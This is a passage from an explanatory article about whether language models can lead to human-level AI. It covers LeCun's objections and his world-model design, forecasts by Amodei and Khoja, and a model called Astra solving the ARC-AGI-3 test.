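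Yann LeCun, whose networks learned to read handwritten digits in the 1990s, hasn't changed his view. In September 2026 he said that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that mostly learns from text won't understand how the physical world behaves. A 2025 result from Khoja and Hiscott gives this some support. They reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

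LeCun's alternative is a network that learns from observations of the world to predict what will happen next in abstract terms, without predicting every pixel. In a 2022 paper, he proposed combining this network with modules for perception, memory, action and other functions, most of which would learn by gradient descent. The design has many parts, but it relies largely on one learning rule. So his objection, like Sutton's, is to language models in particular and not to relying on a single technique.

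Others expect current methods to get most of the way to AGI. Amodei said that continual learning might come from ideas "very close to the ideas we have now". Khoja, who helped design the ten-ability test, gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model that scored at least 95 points on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His forecast assumes that the memory breakthrough will arrive on time. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

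Predictions about which methods will fail can go out of date quickly. When every leading model was still failing ARC-AGI-3, Harvey wrote in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that the models that eventually solved it would be "a different kind of smart". ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people even when they succeeded. Astra, the next major version in OpenAI's GPT series, proved ARC Prize wrong within six months. Whether Harvey was also wrong depends on how different Astra is from its predecessors, and OpenAI hasn't revealed enough for outsiders to judge.
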